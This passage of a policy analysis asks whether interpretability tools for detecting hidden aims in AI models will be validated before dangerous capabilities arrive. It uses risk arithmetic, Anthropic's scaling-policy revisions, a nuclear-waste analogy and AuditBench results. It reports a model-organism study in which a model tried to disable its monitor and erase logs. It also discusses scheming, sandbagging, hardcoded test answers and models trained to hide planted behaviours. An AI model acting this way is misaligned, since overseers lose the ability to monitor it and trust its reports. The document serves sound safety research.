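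Nick Cammarata, who once came away from interpretability research pessimistic, now thinks he may have found that networks are much easier to understand than people assumed, and that we might understand them soon. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* discusses his claim and warns that he may be wrong about the breakthrough or what it means. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up whose business is interpretability. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that the tools can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use.

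These swings are a reason to give less weight to any forecast made soon after an exciting result, as Amodei's was, or during a gloomy period. A reviewer should probably spread the possible arrival dates over many years and leave some chance that the tool never arrives.

### Asking AI to do the research

Developers who worry about the schedule often hope that AI systems will do much of the work. Even the researcher who thought high reliability was out of reach made an exception for this possibility, because it was hard to predict what thousands of AI systems as good as the best interpretability scientists might find. Such systems could, for example, examine every feature in a dictionary one by one. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which began in 2023, was based on a similar hope.

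The hope is no longer far-fetched. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news item on Amodei's November essay. Amodei says today's AI can't build its own successor without people but may soon be able to.

However, a plan that relies on automated research also needs AI systems that are good enough to invent the tool, and it needs them before models become dangerous. If there is a 60% chance that such systems arrive early enough, and a 50% chance that they are trustworthy if they do, this route has at most a 30% chance of working, because they might still fail to solve the problem. An AI system that can do original research on the internals of frontier models may also be close to having the capabilities that the tool was meant to guard against.

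Automation may also speed up everything else. Let the remaining work on the tool take *W*ₜ years at today's pace, and the remaining work on the dangerous capability *W*꜀ years. If AI makes the first kind of work *s*ₜ times faster and the second *s*꜀ times faster, the tool is ready in time only if

*W*ₜ / *s*ₜ ≤ *W*꜀ / *s*꜀

If the tool needs six more years of work and the capability needs three, AI has to speed up interpretability at least twice as much as capabilities for the tool to be ready in time. If AI sped up both threefold, the capability would arrive in one year and the tool in two. The tool would be one year late instead of three, but people would have much less time to validate it or notice that something was wrong.

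A sudden supply of skilled labour might help interpretability more than it helps the training of frontier models, because, as Amodei notes, researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. Developers can also decide what their AI systems work on. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would be more useful, since two weeks is a short head start for a research programme that may need years.

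There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, relays Amodei's estimate of a 90% chance that the "country of geniuses" arrives within ten years. One of Amodei's remaining doubts is about work whose results are hard to verify. Interpretability fits that description fairly well, since it has no ground truth. Capabilities research usually has a score to improve, and AI systems have learned fastest where a score exists.

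Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment as a whole needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, which adding more researchers could not shorten. Nobody knows the answer, but even a small amount of serial work can make the tool late. If two of the six years of work on the tool can't be shortened, an unlimited supply of AI researchers will still take two years, and the tool will arrive a year after the capability in the example.

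The AI systems helping to build the tool may also be untrustworthy. A misaligned system would have a motive to build a tool that overlooks models like itself. A system that aimed only to score well could produce a tool that does well on the known tests and badly elsewhere.

Ball recounts an Anthropic experiment with a model that researchers had deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating was possible. They asked it to write a hard mathematical proof while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't solve the problem honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the version it was trained from. Because this was a model organism, the result doesn't show that an ordinary Claude would behave this way, but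 it does show what a badly trained research assistant might do when it can't succeed honestly. A claim about a model's hidden aims is also much harder to check than a proof.

People can reduce the problem by testing what the helpers produce on planted flaws that the helpers have never seen. They could then trust the result without having to trust the helpers, at least for the kinds of flaw they know how to plant. It would also help to know how much of the work AI is doing. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a warning from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, about handing AI development over to AI. Apollo wants companies to report to the government how far they have automated that development.

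### Putting the two dates together

A reviewer can combine the two forecasts with simple arithmetic. Imagine that the dangerous capability arrives in one of four years, and that someone has estimated the chance of a validated tool being ready by each. For every possible year, multiply the chance that the capability arrives then by the chance that the tool is ready, and add up the results:

P(in time) = Σ P(capability arrives in year *t*) × P(tool ready by year *t*)

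All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Year the capability arrives | Chance of that year | Chance the tool is ready by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 2032 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2036 | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 33% |

The readiness figures are fairly generous. The 85% chance by 2036 is about what someone who accepted Amodei's strong bet might estimate. Even so, the tool is late in two cases out of three. More than half of the 33% chance that it is ready in time comes from the last row, so the plan depends largely on the capability not arriving until 2036, which has a one in five chance.

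People disagree a great deal about the second column. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, would put the figures for the early dates at least as high. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano also fears that developers' risk assessments would not detect the danger until too late. Readers who expect no such system before the 2040s can substitute their own figures, and will find the timing much less worrying.

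The table assumes that the tool is achievable. A reviewer who sees a 40% chance that foreseeable research will not produce a tool of the required reliability should multiply the table's result by 0.6, which leaves about 20%.

The estimate also depends on what "ready" means. If the third column describes a finished tool that still needs a year of validation, the tool has to be finished a year before the capability arrives. The 33% then falls to about 26%, assuming that no such tool exists in 2026 and that the chance of readiness rises evenly between the dates in the table. Internal use before the launch makes the deadline earlier still.

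The two dates are probably correlated, because both would come sooner if AI research were automated quickly and later if automation disappointed. Multiplying the columns instead assumes that the dates are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the reviewer's estimate of the other. If the capability arrives in 2027, the tool is more likely than usual to be early, and if the capability arrives in 2036, the tool is more likely than usual to be late.

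With a moderate link of this kind, the chances of readiness in the four cases might be 10%, 18%, 35% and 65%. The chance of having the tool in time then drops from 33% to about 28%, even though the overall chance of having it by any given year can stay the same. If the two dates are perfectly linked, so that futures rank in the same order from fastest to slowest on both, the chance of having it in time is only 10%.

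Linking the two dates lowers the chance that the tool will be ready in time, even though automation speeds up the tool. The tool is usually late, and it is ready in time mainly in futures where interpretability goes well while capabilities advance slowly. The link makes those futures rarer. If the tool were normally ready well ahead of time, the same link would help, because the tool would rarely fall behind.

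Governments and developers can make a late capability more likely to coincide with an early tool if they slow capabilities down and spend the time on safety research. If the order is completely reversed, so that the earliest tool dates go with the latest capability dates, the chance that the tool is ready in time rises to 40%.

Amodei is asking for roughly that arrangement, and the same numbers can be used to estimate how much the extra time would help. Delaying every capability date by one year, while work on the tool continues at full speed, raises the chance that the tool will be ready in time from 33% to about 40%. A two-year delay raises it to about 48%, assuming readiness reaches 90% by 2038. The gain would be smaller if interpretability researchers needed more capable models to help them, because the delay would slow their work too.

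Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic, acting alone, postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In this example, six weeks would add less than one percentage point to the chance that the tool is ready, and only if Anthropic's competitors waited as well.

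## Working out how much confidence the plan can claim today

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 33% chance that the promised tool will be ready in time, as in the invented timeline above. To judge how safe the plan is, the reviewer also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without the tool, and whether the developer would hold the model back if the tool weren't ready.

### Putting the tool and the gate into one sum

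A short formula combines these:

R = p·r₁ + (1 − p)(1 − h)·r₀

R is the remaining risk that the project causes a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the tool is ready in time. The risk is r₁ with the tool and r₀ without it. The chance that a gate stops the project if the tool isn't ready is h. If the gate does stop it, the developer releases nothing, so that case adds no risk.

Take p = 33%, r₁ = 1% and r₀ = 10%, all of them invented. Without a gate, h is zero and the remaining risk is

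0.33 × 1% + 0.67 × 10% ≈ 7%

With a gate that has an 80% chance of holding, it is

0.33 × 1% + 0.67 × 0.2 × 10% ≈ 1.7%

To claim a risk of 2% without a gate, a developer would need p to be about 89%. If p stays at 33%, a gate that holds 75% of the time would be enough.

| Chance the tool is ready (p) | No gate | Gate holds half the time | Gate holds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
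| 50% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 89% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

When there is no gate to begin with, each extra percentage point on p (research) lowers the risk by 0.09 points, slightly more than the 0.067 points from each extra point on h (the gate). But because a developer can decide how firm its gate is and nobody can decide when a discovery arrives, a credible gate can support more confidence today than optimism about research can.

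The 1.7% is today's estimate of the risk from the whole project, including the more than half of cases in which the developer never releases the model. If the developer does release it, the average risk is about 3.6%. On release day the developer will also know whether it has the tool, so the correct figure will be 1% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. A company that quoted 1.7% while releasing a model without the tool would be understating the risk, because that figure includes the chance that the gate would prevent the release, which it had just failed to do.

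All the inputs are guesses, but readers can argue with a published guess, and the MIRI critique was right to ask for one.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the tool as either ready or not, but in practice people have to judge whether it is ready, often when a launch depends on the answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer passes a tool that doesn't work. The 80% gate then leaves a risk of about 3.3%, roughly double the earlier figure. Even a gate that always holds when the developer judges the tool unready leaves a risk of 2.3%, because the developer may pass the tool by mistake.

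The calculation also leaves out rivals. If this developer stops, another company may release a model in its place. If that happens half the time and the other model is just as risky, the total risk with the 80% gate is a little over 4%, which is still better than 7%. But if a rival is certain to step in with a model that carries a 20% risk, the total rises to about 12%, and the gate makes the world less safe. Much of the argument over whether a company should promise to pause is about which case is closer to the truth.

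The formula also leaves out what people lose when a useful model stays unreleased. If the gate holds more than 90% of the time, improving the tool's prospects raises R slightly, since releasing a checked model carries a 1% risk and releasing nothing carries none. That isn't a reason to stop the research, because a reviewer has to weigh the loss from delay separately.

Finally, a gate on public release does nothing about harm during training or internal use.

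### What makes a gate credible

Nobody can look up h, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence. A company's own staff know most about it, but they have a reason to keep quiet, because an accurate account of how little delay the company would tolerate might make it look reckless.

The wording of the condition is the easiest part to check. An outsider who sees the test results can tell whether a monitor met a requirement to catch 95% of planted sabotage before release, whereas only the company can tell whether it is "confident" in its safeguards.

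It also matters who can change the rule. If a board can amend it in an afternoon, the rule constrains the company only as long as the board wants to keep it. Amodei writes of developers being "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and a legal requirement would still apply if the company changed its mind. Without one, a developer can explain the rule to its employees and ask them to hold management to it, which at least makes the rule harder to abandon quietly.

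The length of the wait probably matters most. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk from a model was low. It says its old Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that the cost was reasonable. So the policy worked when the company could see how to meet the requirement.

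Preparing for ASL-4 went differently. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the personal account of Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy. He says that the urgency had gone, and that staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much for the sake of security.

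He was writing mainly about information security, but an interpretability tool that can rule out hidden aims is the same kind of requirement, one that nobody yet knows how to meet. A developer might well wait two months for such a tool, but seems much less likely to wait six years. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the tool is only months late, in which case the gate holds 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is years late, in which case the gate holds 20% of the time. Then h is about 38%, and the remaining risk in the example is about 4.5%. A reviewer who assumes the delay will be short will greatly overestimate h.

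A record of costly stops would be good evidence, but that record is thin. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay, so a short pause need not be ruinous. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether to continue, so the episode is weak evidence about a stop that could last for years.

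### Anthropic's promise to pause

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment set a condition for training and deployment, though a vague one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

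The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement for a strong argument that a very capable model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes alignment assessments that use interpretability, but the policy doesn't set a result that a model must achieve in them.

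Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The leading American companies are so close together that this condition may not hold for long, if it ever does. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches them, but the promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such arguments.

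"Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating research, which Anthropic has revised more than once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This may be sensible, since the threshold is meant to capture AI progress that speeds up further AI progress. But the company that would have to delay also decides what counts, so outsiders should trust the threshold less.

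In the same version, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The policy has included some form of this sentence since April. That wording would fail Bowman's test, because a sceptic about AI risk could strongly consider a pause and then carry on.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

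Anthropic added in its announcement that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high either. A pause on such evidence would be hard to justify to competitors and governments. Anthropic also said it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

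Karnofsky gives a more uncomfortable reason, which is that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged Anthropic. That created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. If he is right, a strict gate can make the evidence worse and lead to another form of the false "ready" in the formula, because the people who measure the danger know how much an alarming result would hurt the company.

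He also prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and some evidence suggests that these work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its public bug bounty, and it had "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, almost three months early. Publishing a target can evidently help a company get research done, at least when it already has a technical path in mind. But missing the target would not have stopped any model, so the goal raises p but does not change h.

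#### The critics, and whether the old gate was real

Many critics felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Critics repeatedly complained that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

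Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that his own writing on if-then commitments, whose general form he set out in a Carnegie paper, had proposed escape clauses from early on. He had also seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

The policy's text partly supports him. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis on the research institute GovAI's blog, traces the escape clause through the policy's versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By then, whether the restrictions held depended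 on what competitors did, even if people at the company spoke of binding themselves.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first and then became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. Under the formula, if the gate's real chance of holding had always been 30%, readers who believed it was 80% would have put the remaining risk at 1.7% when it was about 5%. Withdrawing the promise would correct their estimate without increasing the actual risk.

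However, this assumes that the promise had no effect on h. A company that breaks a public rule damages its reputation, and perhaps loses staff or draws attention from regulators. The prospect of those consequences is part of what makes it stop. Williams and Freund likewise expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release to cause less of a reaction than a broken promise to pause. On this view, version 3 lowered h as well as describing it more accurately. Both effects are probably real, and nobody outside the company can tell which is larger.

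Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. It publishes regular reports on its overall risk, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says it ultimately depends on trust. He also relays another critic's argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when the answer might trigger a pause, that is a sign that voluntary self-government has failed.

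### Would any company wait for proof?

Before version 3 appeared, an AI safety researcher had argued that nobody should expect developers to wait. The researcher estimated a less than 20% chance that the leading companies would make a high-assurance safety case if AI that beats top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrived within four years. Such a case is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, with 0.25% as the researcher's limit.

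Security was one obstacle, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gives. The other was scheming, where a model hides its aims and behaves well until it can safely do otherwise. Even if the evidence from behaviour, model organisms and the system's design all turned out well, the researcher could imagine getting the probability of scheming down only to about 3%, and gave that outcome about a 15% chance. The developer would still have to cut the risk about twelvefold by other means. There was perhaps a 40% chance that AI control couldn't cut the risk even tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. Fully reverse-engineering a model in time was very unlikely. Simpler methods that use a model's internals might work, but the developer would struggle to trust them, because no test bed closely resembles real scheming.

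Automated research didn't solve the timing problem. On optimistic assumptions, AI labour might add the equivalent of six years of safety work before the dangerous systems arrived, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case themselves.

A model may have an 80% chance of being safe without anyone being able to tell whether it is. If the developer releases it, the risk is 20%. A validated tool would let the developer release the model if it is safe and stop if it isn't. This is much of the appeal of interpretability, and it requires both a tool that can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones and a release process that acts on the result.

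The researcher didn't expect the gate to trigger a pause. A pause long enough to produce a high-assurance case might last many years, and the company would no longer be a frontier developer. A company would probably continue even if it thought it was imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, although some might stop if they thought the risk was above 50%. The researcher also thought that a relatively responsible company often *shouldn't* stop, because it could use its own powerful but unproven systems to reduce the danger from other developers' systems.

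These probabilities are one person's judgement, and the argument is weaker if governments force everyone to wait. Companies have also since shown that they will accept pauses of weeks. But a plan to have the tool, or to wait if it isn't ready, needs at least one of those outcomes to be likely, and this well-informed researcher doubts both. The researcher also concluded that if a bad result wouldn't change what the company does, running the test adds little to safety, except perhaps as evidence that could persuade someone else.

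### Licensing reactors on the promise of a repository

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear waste. Reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the country had no permanent place to put it. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, said it would not keep licensing them unless it had reasonable confidence that the waste could and would be disposed of safely in due course. This made further licensing conditional, but only on the NRC's own confidence.

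In 1979, a federal appeals court ruling in *Minnesota v. NRC* told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to properly examine whether there would be a place for the waste from two nuclear plants by the time their licences expired, between 2007 and 2009. If not, the commission had to examine whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

The NRC answered in 1984 with its first "waste confidence" decision. It found reasonable assurance that at least one underground repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, the same date by which the plants needed one. It also found that spent fuel could be stored safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired.

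The forecast then moved:

| Year of the finding | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely wait after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | Within the first quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

By 2010 the government was trying to withdraw its application to build the repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site Congress had allowed it to pursue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by removing the date from its forecast that a repository would become available. The forecast could no longer be proved wrong by a missed deadline, and the commission continued to treat it as grounds for confidence.

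With these findings, the NRC settled the matter for all reactors at once. People who opposed a particular plant's licence therefore couldn't use the licensing hearings to challenge the forecast of what would happen to that plant's fuel after it closed.

New York, several other states, a Native American community living beside a plant, and environmental groups sued. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the appeals court threw out the 2010 findings. The commission had said it was confident of getting a repository, but it hadn't examined the environmental effects of never getting one. Environmental review law requires an agency to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, unless the chance is remote enough to ignore. After decades of failure, the chance of never having a repository was not remote. The court also found that the NRC hadn't looked carefully enough at leaks and fires in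 the pools where plants keep their spent fuel.

In the formula's terms, the commission had given a high p but declined to work out r₀. The judges told it to work out r₀, but they didn't replace its forecast with their own or order it to close reactors.

The NRC then stopped issuing final licences that depended on the findings until it had done the work, which took about two years. In 2014 it published an analysis that included the case where no repository is ever built. The NRC assumed that people would keep guarding the fuel and replace the storage casks about once a century, and it resumed licensing on that basis. The appeals court upheld the new rule in 2016, and there is still no repository.

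Defenders of nuclear power can point out that the missing repository hasn't led to a catastrophe, because storage in pools and dry casks has worked well enough. The NRC could have relied on that fallback openly from the start. But engineers have decades of experience with spent fuel, while a developer that lacks a tool for detecting hidden aims has no comparable record to show that a much more capable model will be harmless until it has one. Unlike spent fuel, the model may also be able to work against its safeguards.

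California dealt with the same problem in 1976 by banning new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, and it stayed in force for decades. Because a legislature had set the condition, neither the power companies nor the NRC could relax it when the repository was late. This made the ban a far more credible safeguard than the NRC's confidence. But the state also gave up the electricity that new reactors might have produced, and critics can reasonably ask whether the ban was worth that loss.

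### Going ahead without the tool

The best case for proceeding anyway starts with safety research. Some problems appear only in capable models, so a company that stops building them may be limited to studying the problems of older ones. Rivals won't wait, so a careful developer that stops may also give the lead to a careless one. Finally, every plan involves uncertainty. Regulators license aircraft, drugs and reactors without proof that nothing will go wrong, so it would be odd to demand certainty only from AI companies.

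Much of this is right, but it supports less than developers sometimes want it to. The need to study frontier models is a reason to train some and examine them under strong containment, but it is a reason to sell access to them only insofar as sales pay for the research. The argument about rivals can justify taking a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A developer that relies on it should write something like "We think there is a 7% risk if we go ahead and a 12% risk if we stop." Readers could then ask where the 12% comes from, and whether the developer has tried to get its rivals to stop as well. The formula involves a lot of uncertainty, but a plan can't work out only the good branch, which is roughly what the NRC did.

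The most serious objection to relying on future interpretability breakthroughs is that it weakens the pressure to use safeguards available now. A company that expects to be able to read its models' aims by 2028 has less reason to adopt slower deployment, stricter access controls or more human review today. Regulators who hear the same forecast may decide that the problem is under control. The waste findings suggest how this can happen without anyone lying, since the forecast in that case gave officials a reason not to ask about leaking pools.

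There is little evidence that this happens in AI. Karnofsky describes a somewhat different problem. A distant and daunting requirement failed to create urgency, and attention to protecting model weights may have crowded out more ordinary security work. Hopes for interpretability might similarly crowd out work on monitoring and containment, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both spent heavily on that work while those hopes were high.

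In the example, the risk is 10% with no gate and no prospect of a tool, and a 33% chance of the tool cuts it to 7%. By the formula, complacency would cancel that whole gain only if it raised the risk without the tool from 10% to about 14.4%, an increase of nearly half. That seems like a lot, so the objection is probably not a good reason to give up on the research or to stop talking about it. But a much smaller effect would still make the plan's figure wrong. If complacency raised r₀ only to 12%, the remaining risk would be about 8.4%, and a developer that still quoted 7% would be understating the risk by ignoring the effect of its own optimism.

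## Setting milestones that would justify more reliance

A developer that hopes to rely on an interpretability tool should state in advance which results would justify relying on it more. Otherwise any encouraging paper can be counted as progress, and reviewers have no agreed basis for raising or lowering their estimate of the chance that the tool will be ready in time.

The milestones below put such results in order. They combine several published proposals and are not an adopted standard. A tool has to meet them separately for each job.

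| Step | What someone has to show | Reliance it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted flaws | The tool finds flaws that other people planted, without hints | Using it for leads that investigators then check |
| 2. Added value | Auditors find more with the tool than with black-box tests alone, given equal effort | Spending part of every audit on it |
| 3. Natural flaws | The tool finds flaws that nobody planted, and another method later confirms them | Supporting evidence in a safety case, for that kind of flaw |
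| 4. Outside measurement | Outsiders measure its miss rate on cases they built | A published error rate in the safety case, for the kinds of flaw tested |
| 5. Frontier model | The tool works on a frontier model before release | Load-bearing evidence about that model, until the validation expires |
| 6. Binding result | A bad or missing result stops the release | Counting on the tool in a plan for a future model |

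A developer could use a scan to decide whether to release a model before anyone has measured how often the scan misses problems. If the model passed, the developer would release it without knowing how reliable that result was.

### Grading the tool's explanations

Researchers need an agreed way to judge the explanations that a tool produces. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose one, because papers use incompatible measures and often report hand-picked examples. Their framework has five dimensions, and they want a strong method to do well on all of them:

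- Attribution faithfulness: the importance a method assigns to a part of the model matches what happens when researchers change that part.
- Completeness: the parts it identifies account for most of the behaviour.
- Stability: the findings survive a new random starting point, small changes of settings and reworded prompts.
- Causal validity: the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
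- Human interpretability: people who see the explanation predict the model's behaviour, or repair its errors, better than people who don't.

Causal validity is the easiest to show in numbers. Given a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour,

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit switched off ÷ score of the whole model)

sufficiency = score with only the circuit active ÷ score of the whole model

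If a model lies on 80% of a set of prompts, but on only 20% when researchers switch off a suspected circuit, the circuit's necessity is 75%. If the model lies on 48% when they neutralise everything else, the circuit's sufficiency is 60%. Specificity is the share of the circuit's total effect, across the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours, that falls on the target. Switching the circuit off reduces lying by 60 points, so if it also changes the control behaviours by 20 points in total, specificity is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. These would be good results for a research paper, but with the circuit off, the model still lies on one prompt in five through some other mechanism.

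The survey also sets out a protocol. Researchers specify the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success, choose baselines such as random directions or ordinary probes, apply the method with varied settings, measure all five dimensions, and report every result, including failures. Barez and colleagues admit that the pass marks may be arbitrary, that human studies are slow and expensive, and that a method may do well on factual recall but badly on reasoning. Nobody has yet turned the dimensions into shared benchmarks.

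A bigger gap for a safety plan is that every causal measure in the framework requires a known behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model lies therefore can't calculate necessity or sufficiency for lying. So a tool could score well on all five dimensions without anyone knowing its detection rate.

The framework is still useful at particular milestones. Testing causal validity can show whether a tool found the cause of a planted or natural flaw. The baselines and human studies help assess how much value the tool adds. Stability matters most when outsiders repeat the work, and completeness matters most when developers scan a frontier model. For a result to be binding, the developer has to set a threshold itself.

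### Planted flaws and equal effort

A single experiment can both test a tool on planted flaws and measure its added value. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They then trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

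An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to identify each behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. In every condition, it could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised that to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that has another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

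Tools that read or change internal activity had mixed results. The researchers taught half the models their behaviour with documents describing it and the other half with example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger kind of training. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training, internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

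Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped considerably with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which had shown it features for AI governance and criticism of government. Two black-box tools did better, each leading the investigator to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. A paper that reported only the autoencoder's improvement over chat would therefore look more encouraging than it should.

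On this evidence, internal tools help find some planted flaws but don't yet add much to good black-box testing. Barez and colleagues likewise report that current internal tools have not clearly helped automated investigators. The result may depend on the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify sandbagging models.

The result may also depend on the investigator. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on the clue. But a plan relies on both the tool and its user, so the ladder should score them together.

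The investigator's job was easier than a real audit because it knew there was a behaviour to find, it had ten guesses, and every model was flawed. Without sound models, the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag one. A test without hints should include sound models, and nobody should tell the auditors how many. "Equal effort" refers only to the investigator's effort, not the total computing, because the 25,000 tokens didn't include the tools' output.

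Black-box tests belong on the same ladder. Even the best of them left the behaviour unidentified in 42% of runs.

### Why a few successes prove little

If a tool detects a share *d* of flawed models, and the flaws are independent, it catches all of *n* flawed models with probability *d*ⁿ. To find what a perfect score shows with 95% confidence, a reviewer looks for the detection rate at which that score would be a 5% fluke:

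*d*ⁿ = 0.05

| Flawed models tested, none missed | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 37% |
| 14 | above 80% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

Catching all three model organisms in Grosse's sketch would therefore establish very little about the tool. Allowing one miss raises the number of flawed models the developer needs to 46 to show a 90% detection rate and 473 to show 99%.

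The flaws also have to be different from each other. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each trained into a model in four ways. If a tool caught all 56, its detection rate would seem to be at least about 95%. But if its success depended only on the behaviour, it would have passed only 14 separate tests, which would support a rate of at least about 81%. Repeating the same audit 16 times on one model shows how much the investigator's results vary by chance, but not how well the tool would detect new flaws.

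Small tests can also reject good tools. A tool that truly catches 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 models without a miss. A developer that wants a good tool to pass needs a larger test that allows some misses.

Even 299 successes would probably overstate the tool's reliability, because the calculation treats the test cases as a random sample of the flaws that matter, which nobody can draw. Researchers plant flaws they have thought of, using methods they know, and keep the models in which the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models had narrow extra training, which earlier research found changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Flaws that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find.

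The investigator's success depended a lot on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group, if either, is closer to a future frontier model.

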